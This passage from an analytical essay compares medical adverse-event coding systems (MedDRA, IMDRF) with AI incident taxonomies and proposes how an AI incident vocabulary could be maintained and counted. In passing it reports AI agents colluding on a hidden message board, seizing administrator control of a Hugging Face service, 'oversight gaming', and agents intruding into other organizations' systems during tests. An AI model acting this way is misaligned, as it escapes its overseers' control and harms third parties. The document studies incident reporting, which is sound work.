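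The two delays are closer in length for most incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a list of 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, compiled by the company Manifold Security. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. This probably understates the delay, since the list cannot include incidents that companies haven't disclosed. If change requests arrive evenly through the year, half-yearly releases add an average wait of about 91 days, not counting time for review. Quarterly releases would reduce this to about 46 days and monthly ones to about 15.

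More frequent releases would also mean more version changes, with little benefit for coding public incidents. Manifold's list averages about four incidents a month, so coders could keep the descriptions and recode them after the next release. Missing details are a bigger obstacle. Only 12% of the disclosures included the exact model and version, and only 24% included a full explanation of the root cause. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation should establish facts including which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether agents deceived people or colluded with each other. A reporting form with fields for these facts would improve the counts more than a monthly release would.

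Developers have a stronger reason to want new terms quickly because they can see a behavior long before the public does. An OpenAI team noticed activity on a message board around 26 May. On 27 June other staff traced an alert to agents using a board but advised that the test did not have to stop. The service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI found the next day that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

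A shared term might have helped someone connect the observations from May and June. The term alone would not have been enough, since the staff who investigated in June already knew what the agents were doing. A half-yearly release also could not have supplied it in time, because the first note appeared in May and the attack began before September.

A provisional list could fill this gap without changing the official releases. The MSSO posts weekly files of approved changes. The maintainers of an AI vocabulary could go further and list terms still under review, each with a temporary code. Developers could use these terms to search their own records and alert each other, but the official count would begin only with the next release. If a definition changed before then, as OpenAI's definition of oversight gaming did, no published total would need correction.

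Emergency releases would then be necessary only if many reports arrived that no existing term could describe, as happened with COVID-19. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but it accounted for only one report. If the maintainers did issue an emergency release, they should give it its own version number, which the MSSO did not do in April 2020.

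## How device-problem codes and AI incident taxonomies are maintained

MedDRA mainly describes what happened to patients. Medical device regulators maintain a separate vocabulary that also describes what went wrong with the product, which is closer to what an AI vocabulary would have to do. They release it once a year, while the MSSO releases MedDRA twice a year.

### One device failure in seven lists

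The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators. Its vocabulary consists of seven lists of terms, and every report should have at least one code from each. A coding guide from IMDRF (2026) gives the example of AI software that missed pneumonia on the chest X-ray of a 73-year-old patient with a chronic lung disease. The patient got much worse and needed intensive care. Investigators found that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses.

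| List | Question | One of the codes in this example |
|---|---|---|
| A | What went wrong with the device? | *False Negative Result* |
| B | How did someone investigate? | *Event History Log Review* |
| C | What did the investigation find? | *Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified* |
| D | What was the root cause? | *Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process* |
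| E | What signs or symptoms did the patient have? | *Pneumonia* |
| F | What were the consequences for the patient? | *Delay to Diagnosis* |
| G | Which part of the device was involved? | *Computer Software* |

In the example, AI appears only in the codes for findings and root cause. The failure itself has a general code that would also fit a blood test that missed an infection. To count AI failures of this kind, an analyst has to search the cause codes, which come late. A manufacturer can enter *Conclusion Not Yet Available* in a first report, and until the investigation ends, the codes show only a false negative from computer software.

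Separate lists let coders record an event that nobody can explain. In another of the guide's examples, a woman said that her powered wheelchair had rolled into a busy intersection on its own, but a technician found no fault that would explain it. The report still gets the codes *Unintended Movement* and *Cause Not Established*. An AI vocabulary could similarly record that an agent broke into another company's systems and add the cause months later, so the count of break-ins would not depend on which explanation investigators preferred.

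IMDRF's device terms are less suitable for the agents themselves because they cover malfunctions, deterioration and failures. An agent that breaks into a company's systems to pass its test may have none of these problems.

The guide also has two codes for cases that coders can't classify. *Appropriate Term/Code Not Available* means the vocabulary has no matching term, and *Insufficient Information* means the reporter did not supply enough facts. The guide tells coders who keep choosing the first to consider a change request. In an AI vocabulary, maintainers could use the first code to find missing terms and the second to find developers whose reports were too vague.

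### An annual round of changes

Regulators can request changes, and so can organizations with an interest in medical devices, such as industry, professional and patient associations. IMDRF doesn't accept proposals from individuals. Under the maintenance rules in IMDRF (2020), the requester has to explain how the change would affect existing terms and give an example of an incident that would need the new term. A working group of regulators reviews the requests, and IMDRF's Management Committee makes the final decision. IMDRF publishes a log of its decisions and rejects repeated requests unless the requester gives a substantial new reason.

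The earlier rules, IMDRF (2019), included public consultation on changes to terms. The 2020 rules dropped this step, so outsiders have less opportunity to object before a change becomes final.

Requests that arrive by 1 September can take effect the following March. Ishikawa (2021), in *Adverse Event Terminology and Coding Working Group*, says IMDRF chose March to align with MedDRA's release on 1 March. Missing the deadline by a day extends the wait from six months to eighteen. For example, a request for a term for coordination among agents, based on the detailed reports of 26 August 2026, could have led to a new term in March 2027. If the request had arrived on 2 September, the term would have had to wait until March 2028.

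In the latest round, IMDRF received 380 requests and accepted 128 changes, or about a third, according to its *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026). The MSSO approved at least three quarters of its requests in the two releases compared earlier. But the rates may not be comparable, since several organizations may have asked IMDRF for the same change.

Most of the accepted changes revised existing terms. The release notes from IMDRF (2026) list 43 modified device-problem terms and no new ones. The previous year's release added 36 terms, modified 56 and retired 8 across the seven lists, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL.

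A modified term can cause the same problem as a new one. *False Positive Result* was among the 43 terms and kept its code, so an analyst has to check the change log to find out whether IMDRF narrowed its definition. If it did, the count could fall from one year to the next even though devices produced just as many false positives.

| | MedDRA | IMDRF's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Who can request a change | Subscribers | Regulators and organizations, but not individuals |
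| Who decides | MSSO, with advice from an international panel | IMDRF's Management Committee, on the advice of a working group |
| Regular releases | Two a year | One a year |
| Codes | No built-in meaning | Include the codes of the levels above |
| Old records | Retired LLTs stay in the dictionary | New codes for changes to the hierarchy, so that old codes stay readable |

### Codes that show the hierarchy

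The code for *False Negative Result* is A090803. The letter A stands for the list of device problems, and each pair of digits stands for a level of the hierarchy. Removing the last pair gives A0908, the code for any incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result. An analyst can therefore group reports by shortening their codes, without looking anything up.

The disadvantage is that a term can't move without a new code. IMDRF (2020) explains that the maintainers assign new codes when they change the structure so that existing databases stay compatible. If they moved *False Negative Result* to another group, analysts would have to join the yearly counts under its old and new codes. In MedDRA the term would keep its code, and its counts would stay in one series. IMDRF's method makes the change more obvious, which is useful for analysts who don't read release notes.

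Meaningful codes can also run out. Two digits allow at most 100 terms under one parent, and IMDRF already needs three digits for the second level of its list of components.

Manufacturers can add more detailed terms below IMDRF's for their own use and report the shared term above them. AI developers could do the same. OpenAI could have kept "oversight gaming" as an internal term and revised it six days later without changing anyone else's vocabulary, as long as each case stayed under the same shared term. Companies would need to agree only on the shared terms.

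IMDRF based its list of symptoms largely on MedDRA terms, according to Emergo by UL. In March 2026, IMDRF added a table, prepared jointly with the MSSO, that matches the top two levels of its device-problem list with MedDRA terms. *False Negative Result* is at the third level, so anyone using the table has to convert it as the broader A0908 and loses the distinction between a false negative and a false positive.

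### Taxonomies for AI incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. It had 1,460 incidents when *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examined it. Most entries come from news articles that volunteers submit and editors review.

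The AIID has no single official taxonomy. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe the ones it hosts:

| Taxonomy | What it classifies |
|---|---|
| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | The system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of the failure |
| AI Harm Framework, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | The harm, whether it is tangible, and whether it has already occurred |
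| MIT causal taxonomy | Which entity caused the event, whether it was intentional, and when it happened |
| MIT domain taxonomy | The type of risk, in 7 domains and 24 subdomains |

The AI Incident Tracker, run by the MIT AI Risk Repository, uses the two MIT taxonomies to sort incidents.

In GMF, coders mark each label "known" or "potential", a distinction MedDRA lacks, so they can record a likely cause without presenting it as established. Analysts can then count only the known causes or include the potential ones too.

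Sidhu and colleagues compare what these taxonomies classify, but they don't describe any procedure for requesting, rejecting or retiring a category. The CSET taxonomy has a version number in the AIID ("CSETv1"), but an analyst can't tell from that number alone which incidents would have had a different label under an earlier or later version.

Coverage is a more immediate problem. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the full database. But Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a tool based on a language model classified all 1,200 incidents in their October 2025 copy of the database under both MIT taxonomies. The two papers may describe different sets of labels, one in the database and one that the tool produced separately.

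Automatic labels are much easier to update. If the maintainers split a category, they can rerun the tool on every old report, which is equivalent to recoding from verbatims. They would also have to record which language model and instructions they used, because a new model could change the labels even if the taxonomy stayed the same.

None of the four taxonomies is mainly a list of behaviors. A coder using the MIT causal taxonomy would have to decide whether the attack on Hugging Face was intentional, a judgment the illustrative vocabulary does not require. A coder using the CSET framework would record the damage, but would include the agents' message board only if someone counted it as a harm.

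### One taxonomy or several

Sidhu and colleagues favor more consistent taxonomies because a taxonomy's design determines how far people can combine records from different systems, countries and periods. Without a standard classification, two companies may also prioritize the same kind of incident differently.

Sidhu and colleagues think an incident database can benefit from hosting several taxonomies, because its users have different needs and may reasonably classify the same incident differently. Someone who wants to prevent failures needs to know their causes, while someone who compensates victims needs to know the harm. Sidhu and colleagues are more worried about inconsistent definitions of "incident", because the definition determines what companies have to report by law.

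IMDRF maintains its lists for failures, causes and harm together, with one working group, one set of rules and one release date. The taxonomies in the AIID have separate origins, and whoever changes one doesn't have to check the others.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask how categories can stay meaningful as technology changes without revisions so frequent that counts can't be compared. For example, a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". The comparability condition from the MedDRA examples is part of the answer, because combining terms is much easier than splitting them. A vocabulary should therefore start with narrow terms where reporters already supply the details, and group them under broader ones.

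Another question is whether categories can be mutually exclusive without becoming too coarse. MedDRA avoids this problem by allowing a term to have secondary classes as well as a primary one, though people still have to choose the primary class.

### More use, more looking or more harm

Even if the terms never changed, counts of AI incidents could rise for the same three reasons as counts of drug reports: more use, more reporting or more harm per use. A simple formula separates them:

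reports = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harm reported

Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. Mengesha and colleagues define these opportunities with a question template: "Among [subjects] that [opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?" They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare the rates.

The main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

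| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Harmful conversations increased by two thirds, but the rate per conversation fell by 44%. (The paper prints the last calculation as 3/1.7, but it should be 1.7/3.) Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". Harm is "escalating" if exposure and the rate both rise, "concentrating" if exposure falls but the rate rises, and "receding" if both fall. They leave a trend unclassified when the data are too uncertain.

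A count of news reports would have suggested a sixfold rise instead, as Mengesha and colleagues found 2 matching entries in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Exposure tripled and the rate fell to 0.56 times its earlier level, which leaves a factor of about 3.6 to explain. Part of it may come from more attention to the problem. The type of entry also changed. Both entries for 2024 concerned individual suicides, while those for 2025 include safety tests and general articles about chatbots. Two of these general articles account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 cases that a language model counted in the 12 entries.

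The estimates of harm and exposure are not independent, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of undesired responses, which they took from OpenAI's figures. That share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. An error in the number of users would largely cancel out in the rate, but an error in OpenAI's percentages would not. OpenAI had tested its models on deliberately challenging conversations, and the calculation assumes that other companies' chatbots performed about as well. The apparent improvement therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's account of its own models.

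Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. Their simulation gives "mitigating" a weight of only 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8%, and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. But the simulation treats the errors in harm and exposure as independent, which doesn't match how they made the estimates.

The method also assumes that people report about the same share of harm in both periods, so that any bias cancels out when the periods are compared. A new term breaks this assumption because the share of cases reported under *Unsanctioned coordination among agents* would jump from zero when the term became available, and no exposure figure could correct for that.

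Abraham and colleagues try to correct for reporting more directly. They estimate when incidents happened from the usual delay before publication, divide the counts by exposure, and use Google search data to adjust for public attention. They tested this on self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions. They measured exposure using the state's records of the miles these cars had driven. The AIID had only 75 self-driving car incidents in more than ten years, and none in 57% of the months. The average delay before publication was 170 days.

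They conclude that statistical models alone are not good enough to determine risk from such data. They recommend that experts use the models and their own knowledge of the field to judge which of six phases a type of incident has reached, from no known cases to rare and under control. A phase is less precise than an exact rate, but probably more realistic. The two papers share three authors, so their agreement on exposure is not independent support for the method.

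Finding the right denominator would be difficult for AI agents too. Anthropic found six runs with real intrusions or scanning among 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, or about 4 per 100,000. Most of the 141,006 runs probably had no open internet connection, so the agents in them could not have attacked a real company. A better measure would be the share of agent runs with internet access that enter another organization's system without permission each year. Probably only the developers and their contractors know how many runs had internet access.

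Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts raised the number of incidents from three to four. The behavior looks about 2,500 times rarer at four in 481 million than at three in 141,006, but mostly because the later search included many transcripts with no comparable opportunity for an attack.

### Who could maintain an AI vocabulary

The maintainer of an AI vocabulary would need staff to review requests and write definitions. MedDRA funds this work through subscriptions, while the regulator that chairs IMDRF's maintenance work supplies the secretariat. IMDRF's group has members from 12 regions and the World Health Organization, holds a teleconference every three weeks and meets in person twice a year (IMDRF, 2025). It therefore meets about 19 times a year, which works out to about 20 requests per meeting in the latest round, in addition to its other work. A small AI vocabulary could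 start with an arrangement like IMDRF's if a few governments lent it experts.

Potential users seem interested. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 AI risk and safety professionals; 80% said they would use the method themselves, and 95% said they would use other people's results if the work was sound. The sample was small, and many respondents had already discussed the project with its authors, so the survey is weak evidence of who would pay for it.

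Access to unpublished reports is harder to arrange. The EU's AI Act provides for serious incidents to be reported to national authorities and, for the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the national authorities nor the AI Office has a mandate to combine or publish the reports. California's law and New York's, which applies from 2027, cover only a few developers and do not require public disclosure.

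The legal definitions also leave out useful cases. The EU's definition generally requires harm that has already happened. California's covers a model deceiving its developer even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to produce it. A vocabulary based on either set of reports would miss many small failures and near misses, which are often the first sign of a new behavior.

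A maintainer's independence from developers matters most when it decides whether to add a term that would embarrass them. It could accept money from developers, as the MSSO does from drug companies, if they had no control over its decisions. It would also need to accept requests from individuals. Under IMDRF's rules, a testing organization could propose a term, but an employee who noticed a behavior her employer preferred not to name could not propose one on her own.

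No existing body meets all these needs. The AIID is open to outsiders and has received 934 anonymous submissions, but it depends mostly on what journalists publish. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has government backing and a common framework for reporting incidents, but its incident monitor uses language models to sort news stories and may count one event twice if articles appear more than four days apart. The EU's AI Office is better placed to obtain reports that developers have not published, but its powers cover only one jurisdiction.

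The OECD is probably the best starting point, because its members could agree on terms without developers' permission. It would need an arrangement with regulators such as the AI Office to see confidential reports, or at least receive coded summaries. Regulators should probably also collect data on how much AI systems are used. In California, companies must report collisions involving self-driving cars, and the state has records of the miles driven, so analysts can calculate collision rates.
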